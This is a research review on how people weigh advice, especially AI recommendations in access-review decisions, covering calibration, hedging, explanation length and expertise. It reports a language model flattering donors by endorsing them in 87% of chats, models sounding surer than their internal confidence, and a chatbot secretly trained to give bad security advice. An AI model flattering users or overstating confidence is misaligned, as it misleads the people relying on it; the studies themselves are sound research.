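Studies usually find that people discount advice, giving their own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants responded to the quality of the advice but discounted both good and poor advice. They formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and the way they revised those opinions suggested that an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

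In one of Yaniv's later experiments, students gave advice less weight than they should have. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again with a randomly chosen student's estimate and could revise their answer. They earned a bonus for each final estimate with a smaller error than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students had a mean below 0.5. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

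The students lost little accuracy by discounting the advice. It cut their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, a statistically insignificant difference. The further gain is small because, by the variance formula, a constant weight of 0.27 already reduces the error variance by 39% for two equally accurate people with independent errors, compared with 50% at the ideal weight of 0.5.

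But a mean weight of 0.27 doesn't imply that anybody used that weight. A person who keeps the first answer 73% of the time and adopts the advice 27% of the time has the same mean. If the two estimates are equally accurate and this person can't tell which is better, the advice doesn't make their answers more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze report that participants in four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009) chose one estimate outright in close to half of all cases, took the midpoint in about 20%, and used some other weight in the rest. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describe the resulting graph as having three peaks, at 0, 0.5 and 1.

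Soll and Larrick concluded that people should average estimates more often. Choosing one estimate is better only when one is much more accurate and people can easily tell which. Choosing then has a larger advantage if both estimates share a bias, which averaging can't remove. Bednarik and Schultze showed that when errors are independent and unbiased, averaging beats choosing the better estimate until one error variance is three times the other. They also showed that roughly weighting each estimate by its accuracy beats both strategies over a wide range of conditions, but not when people badly misjudge which is more accurate.

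A yes/no decision has no midpoint, so when the operator and the AI disagree, the benefit of advice depends on the operator picking the right side often enough. The laboratory finding that almost any moderate weight on advice helps therefore doesn't apply to most access decisions. It applies only if the operator thinks in probabilities before deciding, or can approve something in between, such as access for an hour.

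In one of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated advice for 76 participants by adding years to their first estimates of a date or subtracting years from them, so that half the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. Averaged across the groups and distances he reports, participants gave helpful advice a weight of about 0.34 and unhelpful advice about 0.28. They could tell the two apart only slightly, and their accuracy barely improved.

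People who know more discount advice more. In the first experiment, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a mean weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. In another, the more knowledgeable participants gave advice near their own estimate a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17, while the less knowledgeable showed no clear pattern. An experienced reviewer may therefore discount an AI's warning most when it is most surprising, which is when it could correct a serious mistake. But other researchers have found that people give distant advice more weight, or that distance makes no difference. When Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the mix of orange and blue on a screen with a machine's help, simple averaging described their behavior best.

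In a meta-analysis of 129 samples with 17,296 participants, the mean weight was 0.39, which is higher than Yaniv's figure. The mean was 0.48 when participants had reason to think the advice was good, 0.37 when they had no information either way and 0.32 when they had reason to think it was poor. The last two did not differ reliably. The true average may be lower, because the analysis showed signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also commonly record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average.

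When people in these studies had no information about the advisor's quality, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on uncertain or subjective ones. An access request usually has a right answer, but the operator may never learn it, so neither figure clearly applies.

The same analysis found no link between the weight of advice and how individualist a country's culture is. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, argue that differences between the studies' tasks could have hidden such a link. They gave German and Chinese participants an identical task that didn't depend on local knowledge. Both groups used advice too little, but the Chinese participants used it more, mainly because they averaged the advice with their own estimates more often.

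### Why people discount advice

One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and don't adjust it enough. But *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) cites experiments in which people discounted advice even when they received it before seeing the task, and so had no first answer to start from. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain the three peaks, because it should produce many small adjustments instead of a mixture of none, half and all.

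Yaniv and Kleinberger favored another explanation, that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. This fits the finding that people who know more discount advice more, since they can think of more support for their first answer. It fits less well with evidence, also cited in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, that people discount advice about unfamiliar situations, where they have hardly any reasons of their own.

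A third possible explanation is that people think they are better than others. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) tested this against the missing-reasons explanation and found that neither adequately explained the results. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that the mechanisms may also work together.

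*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people give advice too little weight because they don't know how good the advisor is. Across two experiments, 89 people judged the direction of moving dots and stated their confidence, then saw the judgment and confidence of one of seven artificial advisors. One advisor was set to be 20% more accurate than the participant, and another was designed to match the participant's behavior. The researchers calculated the best possible answer on each trial from the information the participant had. Participants adapted to the different advisors but still gave their own judgment and confidence too much weight, even in the second experiment, when they received explicit descriptions of their own performance and the advisor's. They fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have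 achieved when they had the better advisors.

Publishing an AI's accuracy next to its recommendation is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the participants had the relevant numbers and still did not apply them consistently to individual decisions.

Discounting advice may also be a reasonable habit that only looks like an error in the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside the laboratory too much trust can do them serious harm. Laboratory advisors rarely have a reason to mislead anyone, so an operator who deals with attackers, or with an agent asking for permission to do what it has already planned, has more reason to discount advice than participants do.

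These explanations lead to different predictions about AI advisors. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, they should discount it less when an AI gives a fluent justification with every recommendation, whether the advice is right or wrong. The fuller display in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had that effect. If people discount advice because they are attached to their first opinion, operators who see the recommendation before forming an opinion should discount it less. Yaniv (2012) found that people without a prior opinion weighted other people's estimates more evenly. Many access products show the recommendation together with the request, so their operators may discount advice less than the students who guessed dates did.

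### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers have disagreed for a decade about whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. The term algorithm aversion comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. Participants could use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. According to Love and colleagues, people who saw the algorithm make a mistake lost more trust than people who saw a human make the same one.

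In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same numerical advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the studies set different tasks. Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and had to choose between its forecast and their own, while Logg's typically had no information about past mistakes and could adjust their estimates partway toward the advice.

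In access decisions, operators hear more about wrong refusals than about wrong grants. If seeing an AI's mistakes makes people less willing to rely on it, operators will lose faith in an AI that refuses too much sooner than in one that grants too much.

Vodrahalli and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. They recruited over 1,100 people for their experiments. In four of these, participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income bracket. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice and answered again. The advice was the average answer of about 50 people, with some random changes, but half the participants saw it labelled as an AI's. Everyone read that the source was 80% accurate.

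The label affected whether people used the advice. About two thirds of participants thought an AI would do better than an average person at dating paintings, and in that task advice labelled as AI raised accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for advice labelled as human. In the sarcasm task, 80% expected people to do better, and more participants changed their answers when the advice was labelled as human. Participants who changed an answer gave the advice similar weight under both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues found much the same when dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a lesion. By this account, people's attitude to AI advice varies with the task, so an operator's use of it will depend on whether they think AI is good at reviewing permissions.

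People who rarely change their answers after seeing advice may have reasons other than an aversion to it. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked laypeople to predict whether 50 real defendants would commit another crime. Participants gave a first answer, saw the prediction of a program described as 68% accurate, and answered again. The program's predictions had only a small effect on their answers. Participants followed the program more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for accuracy or told the true outcome after each case.

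By Bayes' rule, a program with 68% accuracy should change someone's mind only if they are less than 68% sure of their answer, assuming its errors are independent of theirs. Participants who were rightly 75% sure of their first answer should have kept it. Many were probably overconfident, but we can't tell that from the switch rate alone.

### Advice from language models

Unlike the algorithms in these experiments, language models argue for their recommendations and answer questions. Experiments comparing them with human advisors have not settled the dispute. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that used mainly one-way messages. In the first, by Leib and colleagues (2024), advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether a human or an AI had written it. In the second, by Babin and Chauhan (2026), people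 in economic games preferred human advice and acted more generously after receiving it.

Maier and colleagues instead let people talk to their advisor. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. One group discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors. Everyone with an advisor was told which kind they had, but only 64% of those with a human advisor believed it.

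Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation, which is large for this kind of research. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 65 for the human advisors, and more often gave facts and reasons. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

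The result is a clear reason not to use ratings as a measure of influence, but it is weaker evidence that AI advice has no effect. Average donations differed by £4.60 between the AI group and the group without advice, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way, so the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or had no effect. Even if the averages were equal, the advice could have raised some people's donations and lowered others'.

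The advisors also gave participants little reason to change their donations. Among advisors who suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for humans. Yet when the researchers asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it adapted to the participant, endorsing what they were doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenging anyone. Participants noticed that the AI was more inclined to agree with them, and those who saw their advisor, human or AI, as more inclined to agree tended to find that advisor less manipulative.

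A donation has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether people accepted bad advice. It is relevant to access decisions because of how the model behaved. An operator who leans towards granting a request and discusses it with an accommodating AI may get several hundred words of support for a decision already made. The weight of advice would be close to zero or undefined because the two never disagreed, but the operator would still be more confident in wrongly granting access.

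## Stated confidence and fluent wording

An operator who can't check a recommendation directly can still notice how sure the advisor sounds. Stated confidence is the certainty an advisor expresses, in numbers or words. Calibration is the match between that certainty and how often the advisor is right. An AI that labels 100 recommendations "90% sure" is calibrated if 90 of them are right and overconfident if only 70 are.

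People can read confidence into three features of a language model's advice: a number such as "95% sure", words such as "certainly" or "I'm not sure, but", and the length and polish of the explanation. The experiments on these features all tested general advice, mostly with medical questions, trivia and photographs.

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, described a mental shortcut they called the confidence heuristic, in which people take an advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Their participants compared two hypothetical financial advisors who forecast the chances that stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the advisor who gave more extreme forecasts and to think he knew more, although he was overconfident.

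Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is sensible when confident advisors are right more often. Suppose a colleague reviewing access requests is right 95% of the time when she says "definitely" and 70% of the time when she says "I think so." An operator who ignored her wording would lose useful information.

Overconfidence can also reduce an advisor's credibility. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with witness testimony in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*. Witnesses lost more credibility for an error when they had been confident about the mistaken detail than when they had been unsure of it. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one.

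Confident advisors who are wrong lose credibility only if the listener learns of the error. In the first study in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants gave low credibility ratings to advisors who were confident and inaccurate. In the second, where information about accuracy was unavailable or costly, confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an advisor was, the less interested participants were in buying the performance record that could have revealed the advisor's errors.

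Access decisions resemble the second study more than the first. People seldom complain when someone is wrongly given access, so an AI that confidently recommends too many approvals can keep a good reputation for a long time.

Confident phrases also may not carry the same information in a language model's output as they do from a careful colleague. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted such phrases on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose text is part of a popular training dataset. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but 104 times in answers. People who needed help wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error". "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were about twice as common in answers as in questions. For these few phrases in this one source, people asking for information expressed certainty more often than people providing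 it.

### What a miscalibrated label costs

Suppose an AI recommends approving 100 access requests and labels every recommendation "95% sure", but only 80 of the requests are legitimate, and a wrong grant does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. To minimize expected harm, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9.1%) of being illegitimate.

An operator who takes the label at face value sees a 5% risk and approves all 100 requests, expecting five wrong grants but getting 20. If a wrong refusal counts as one unit of loss and a wrong grant as ten, the label implies an expected loss of 50 units for approving everything and 95 for refusing everything. At the actual error rate, the losses are 200 and 80, so refusing everything would have been the better choice.

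This reversal happens only when a wrong grant is between four and 19 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. In that range, an operator with no other evidence will grant requests that they would refuse if they knew the AI's real accuracy. At either level of risk, the operator should approve all the requests if the ratio is below that range and refuse them all if it is above.

The label also changes how the operator should treat their own evidence. If they start from a 5% risk, they should grant the request unless they find a warning sign at least 1.9 times as likely in an illegitimate request as in a legitimate one. If they start from the true risk of 20%, they should refuse unless they find reassuring evidence at least 2.5 times as likely in a legitimate request as in an illegitimate one.

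Changing every label to "80% sure" would make the AI calibrated. The operator would then refuse every request, which would lower the cost to 80 units but would not help the operator find the 20 bad requests. Suppose the AI could instead label 60 recommendations "95% sure", of which 57 are right, and 40 "57.5% sure", of which 23 are right. It would still be right 80 times out of 100, and its labels would still be calibrated. The operator could approve the first group and refuse the second, with three wrong grants and 23 wrong refusals, at a cost of 53 units. The cost falls because the labels now help the operator tell sound recommendations from doubtful ones.

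Operators may not learn from experience that a confidence label is inaccurate. If they discover only two of the 20 wrong grants, the AI will appear to be 98% accurate, and "95% sure" will seem slightly too low.

### What a model's confidence reveals

Language models can hold more information about their own reliability than their answers convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

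A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these figures. They read the question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

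To measure how well each set of confidence figures separated right answers from wrong ones, the researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and calculated how often the right one had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers between 0.59 and 0.60. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, those scores correspond to a d' of about 0.9 to 1.1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the readers.

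Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, and readers may have expected the accuracy they were used to from AI. This is less of a problem for the discrimination scores, which compare right and wrong answers within the same set.

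Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound surer than the models' internal figures warrant. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also generate whatever text best fits the answer it has already given, which makes the explanation assertive. The experiments did not test either reason.

Operators usually do not see this internal probability. A model can instead generate a confidence figure as part of its answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) summarises earlier research, which found that these figures can predict whether an answer is correct and are sometimes better calibrated than the internal probabilities. But models are often overconfident, and the quality of the figures varies with the model, the task and how the question is asked.

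A model can also state high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when someone repeats or rewords the question. Vardi and Sedoc therefore propose testing the recommendation itself by asking the same question repeatedly, changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and then making the situation more specific or moving to a related one. Across 100 prompts, recommendations that held up in more of these tests tended to involve choices on which independent people agreed more. The tests also added information beyond the model's stated confidence.

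An access team could do a simple test of an AI's stated confidence by submitting the same ticket several times, even without knowing whether the request is legitimate. If the AI recommends approval three times and refusal twice, a stated confidence of 95% is clearly too high. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the confidence is justified, because a model that accepts a false justification once may accept it every time.

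None of this research shows whether current models' stated confidence is calibrated on access recommendations. An answer with no stated confidence can also mislead, because its reliability depends on how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer.

Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines the rest, so 71% of its answers are right. The second answers only two wrongly and declines the other 38, so 97% of its answers are right. An operator who gets an unhedged answer from each has much better reason to believe the second, but can't tell from the wording alone which kind of model wrote which answer.

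### Confidence as a number

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest early experiment on miscalibrated confidence percentages. In the experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They chose a city, saw an AI's answer with a percentage for its confidence, and chose again. The AI was a script with preset answers, and it was right 70% of the time for every participant. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

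| Average stated confidence | Adoption rate | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The misuse rate, the researchers' measure of following the AI when it was wrong, was 41.3% with the overconfident AI and 28.2% with the calibrated one. Only 26.2% of the people who worked with the overconfident AI recognised this overconfidence, and most thought its confidence was about right. They had practised with it on ten photographs, but nobody had told them which answers were correct.

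In a second experiment, another 126 people were told at the start whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and got the correct answer after each practice photograph. Of those with the overconfident AI, 73.8% recognised that it was overconfident, and the misuse rate fell to 31.6%. But this group also rejected more correct advice. Their adoption rate dropped to 46%, below the 59% for the calibrated AI, which was no more accurate. The group's accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly different from the gain without the warning.

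In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that the AI's percentages were too high also began to doubt its answers. A better response would have been to read "80%" as "70%" and keep using the answers as before. Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which caused the overreaction.

Calibrated numbers may not always produce the best decisions, either. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports that showing an AI as more confident than it was could improve people's final answers. The researchers used data from thousands of decisions to predict how people respond to advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to get the best result. They tested this display on four tasks with hundreds of participants. The finding is plausible if people give good advice too little weight,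 since exaggeration can then correct for this. It also fits the results from Li and colleagues, who raised the numbers by a fixed amount instead of fitting them to people's behavior.

Exaggerating confidence is still a poor choice for access decisions. The right adjustment depends on how much operators discount the advice and how harmful each error is, and both can change. If operators find out that an organisation exaggerated confidence to make them accept more approvals, the organisation also risks the loss of trust that Li and colleagues observed.

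More recent work tests confidence displays on the output of language models. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, generated by the model itself. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded by the probability the model had given them. The d' and c values below are calculated from the published percentages.

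| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.0% | 47.2% | 0.99 | −0.42 |
| One score per answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.57 | −0.45 |
| One score per step | 81.6% | 50.6% | 0.89 | −0.46 |
| Shaded words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 0.97 | −0.69 |

The single score seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the differences in how the groups responded to right and wrong answers were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the score did not help. None of the displays improved accuracy. One likely reason is that the scores were poor, since the researchers deliberately did not select answers for which the scores were informative.

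Shaded words had a clearer effect. They were meant to encourage caution, but they significantly raised overall agreement with the model. The calculated values suggest that people became more willing to accept the model's answers but no better or worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that independently varied whether the AI was right, whether its stated certainty was above or below 50%, and what kind of explanation it gave. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

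High-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right in this experiment, because the researchers had balanced certainty against correctness. The 16-point difference therefore looks like purely a change in the acceptance threshold. But each claim always appeared with the same certainty, and there were only two claims for each combination of certainty and correctness. The low-certainty claims may have had more confusing evidence, which would have made people less likely to accept those verdicts whatever the stated certainty.

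Participants named the AI's certainty as a basis for their decision in only 31% of cases, compared with 67.8% for the evidence documents. They also used nearly half of the verdicts whose certainty was below 50%. A verdict of "false" with 31% certainty literally means that the claim is more likely to be true. Many participants seem to have treated the percentage as a rough indication of strength, if they used it at all. An operator may treat a risk score the same way.

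### Hedging and certainty in words

Small changes in wording can have large effects when people have little other information. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% after "I am sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". "I would answer it's", which claims no particular certainty, got 68%. All the published figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences mean little, but the overall range is too wide to be due to chance.

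Hedging has a smaller effect when people can check an answer in other ways, as they usually can in real use. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions. Some answered without AI. The rest saw answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot, with links to sources, and could search the internet. The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on half the answers, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

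| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(People without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

The AI was right exactly half the time, so the two percentages for each group can be used to estimate how much of the right and wrong advice people accepted. When the AI didn't hedge, people accepted about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. When it used first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These estimates are rough because the published figures come from a statistical model rather than simple averages. They are consistent with an exploratory analysis in which the researchers attributed the gain in accuracy to less over-reliance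 on wrong answers.

It looks as if people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is surprising because the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. The hedges probably prompted people to check the answers, and checking can reveal which ones are wrong. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported using their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

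The benefit of a hedge to an operator would depend on whether the reviewer has something to check. "I'm not sure this person still needs access" could prompt a reviewer to look at recent activity or ask the person's manager. If the reviewer has only the AI's summary, the hedge can do little except make them accept fewer recommendations of every kind.

In this experiment, people who saw first-person hedges did about as well as people with no AI, and people who saw unhedged answers did worse than both. The hedged answers did not help partly because the experiment used an AI that was right half the time on yes/no questions, which is no better than a coin flip. With a mostly accurate AI, the same hedges could cause people to reject good advice or waste time checking it.

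Kim and colleagues emphasise that the precise wording matters, because only first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") had a significant effect on agreement and accuracy compared with unhedged answers. But first-person and impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment is weak evidence that first-person wording works better. People who saw first-person hedges were, however, less willing to use the system in future than those who saw impersonal hedges or none.

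Hedges should help more if they appear when the model is unsure. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

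This was a simulation from existing ratings, so nobody used a system that worked this way. Readers of the matched explanations were better at judging the multiple-choice answers, but their own final answers were no more accurate because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were right only 33% of the time when they overruled it. An access operator who doubts an approval is in a better position, because they can refuse, ask a question or shorten the access instead of having to choose among three other answers.

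### Length and polish

In the same experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a statement of certainty. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones.

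People were no better at telling which answers were right when they read long explanations than when they read bare statements. On the researchers' scale from 0.5 to 1, discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Length therefore raised people's belief in right and wrong answers alike. However, the questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge. An expert might find a mistake in a long explanation that they would miss in a bare statement.

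Spillner and colleagues compared explanation formats in their study of student dropouts. The explanations showed which facts about a student had influenced the AI, with the same content presented as highlights in a table, as a bar chart or as text. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect.

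Among participants who were new to AI, those who saw text switched to 76.7% of right suggestions and 73.3% of wrong ones. They accepted most suggestions (c of about −0.7) and could barely tell which were wrong (d' of about 0.1). Participants with AI experience switched to 51.1% of right suggestions and 36.9% of wrong ones. They were much harder to persuade (c of about +0.2) and perhaps a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones (d' of about 0.4), but they rejected nearly half of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes.

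The researchers did not run a statistical test on this breakdown by right and wrong suggestions, and only 74 people saw the text explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In their statistical model, however, text had a smaller persuasive effect on people with AI experience. This doesn't show that experience was the cause, since people who choose to use AI may differ in other ways.

Participants took about four times as long over their final decision with a text explanation as with no explanation, which suggests that text doesn't persuade people because they skim it. Some of the extra time is reading time, and an organisation can't assume that an operator who spends longer on an AI's justification is examining it more critically.

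Polish is harder to isolate than length, which is easy to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake style for reliability, and that language models encourage this by imitating experts' citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing. They base this argument on a range of earlier work, not on an experiment that varies polish alone. It is plausible because fluent writing used to take some effort and knowledge, and a model can produce it for any conclusion.

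Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiment, people followed 39.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts when a written explanation supported the verdict, 32.1% when it explained the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% when there was no real explanation. These differences were not significant. Warren and colleagues think this is because participants could open the source documents on the same screen, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim.

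Explanations reduced how much of that evidence people read. Participants were more likely to open all the documents without an explanation (83%) than with one (55% to 57%). Similarly, Villavicencio and colleagues found that their diagram of scored steps reduced the estimated chance of a participant clicking a source link from 56% to 32%, without improving accuracy. People seem to treat a clear account of the evidence as a partial substitute for reading the evidence itself.

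Fluent wording is a particular concern when a system writes its justification after making the recommendation, as Microsoft's withdrawn Access Review Agent did. Unless the language model that writes the justification receives the underlying score and instructions to reflect it, a recommendation that barely passed the rule can come with a justification as fluent as one for an obvious case. Reviewers would then be unable to tell from the text which recommendations to check.

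## Expertise and track record

When operators can't tell from a recommendation's wording whether it is sound, their knowledge of the subject or the advisor can help them judge it. But people who feel knowledgeable may not be, and an advisor's past mistakes are useful only to operators who find out about them.

### Skill and felt expertise

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of access requests, and two operators each decide 200 of them. Working alone, the first operator would be right 95% of the time and the second 70%. If their errors are independent of the AI's, the first operator disagrees with the AI on 28 requests and is right about 19 of them. The second disagrees on 68 and is right about only 14. Always following the AI would get 180 requests right, which is worse than the first operator would do alone (190) but much better than the second (140).

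Skilled operators have good reason to accept less advice. They are also better at telling good advice from bad, because they can sometimes see what is wrong with a particular recommendation. Merely feeling skilled also makes people accept less advice, but it doesn't help them pick out the bad advice. If an operator feels expert without being so and never gives way, the AI's advice is wasted.

Novices can follow too much wrong advice because they often lack the knowledge to see a mistake. Experts see more mistakes, but they may also discount advice in general, as the better-informed students in Yaniv's experiments did, and so reject too much advice that would have corrected them.

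In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a general advice study, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured both felt expertise and confidence in particular answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. One question asked whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water (it falls). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

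People who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability were more confident on those subjects and more often right, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about real experts.

Confidence in a particular answer was more useful. When people were 50% sure and the model disagreed with them, they had an estimated 82% chance of switching if their own answer was right and 83% if it was wrong. When they were 90% sure, the figures were 60% and 77%. The estimated d', which measures how well they distinguished the two cases, therefore rises from about 0.04 to about 0.5. Confident people probably had some knowledge to test the model's arguments against. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, though the researchers had chosen questions that people often get wrong.

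### Two security studies of non-experts

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, gave bad security advice to 15 people who were not security professionals. Participants imagined that a new employer had sent them a laptop to set up for working from home, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. They used the chatbot to choose a password, set up antivirus software, configure the firewall, decide whether to encrypt the drive and set the screen lock. For each person's last two tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. They varied the order of the tasks so that the same task came with good advice for some people and bad advice for others.

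Participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks by following the advice. The paper also says that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks rather than 16. Participants did notice a difference between the chatbots. The researchers classified 34 of 42 responses to the good chatbot as trusting, but only 11 of 28 responses to the bad one.

Some people followed advice they distrusted. One participant with little confidence in the firewall advice said, "I have no experience with firewall configuration, so I followed the instructions." Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet. A third, who disliked AI and said they didn't trust it, opened two firewall ports as the chatbot had advised.

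Opening a port is the task most like granting access, because it lets outside traffic reach the computer. Participants could have left the ports closed, but they were told to use the chatbot's advice to set up the firewall so that they could send and receive files, and they had no internet access to check that advice. These conditions probably raised compliance, so 16 out of 30 is a poor estimate of how often employees would follow bad advice at work. Still, the study shows that doubt alone may not stop someone who has a task to finish and no other plan.

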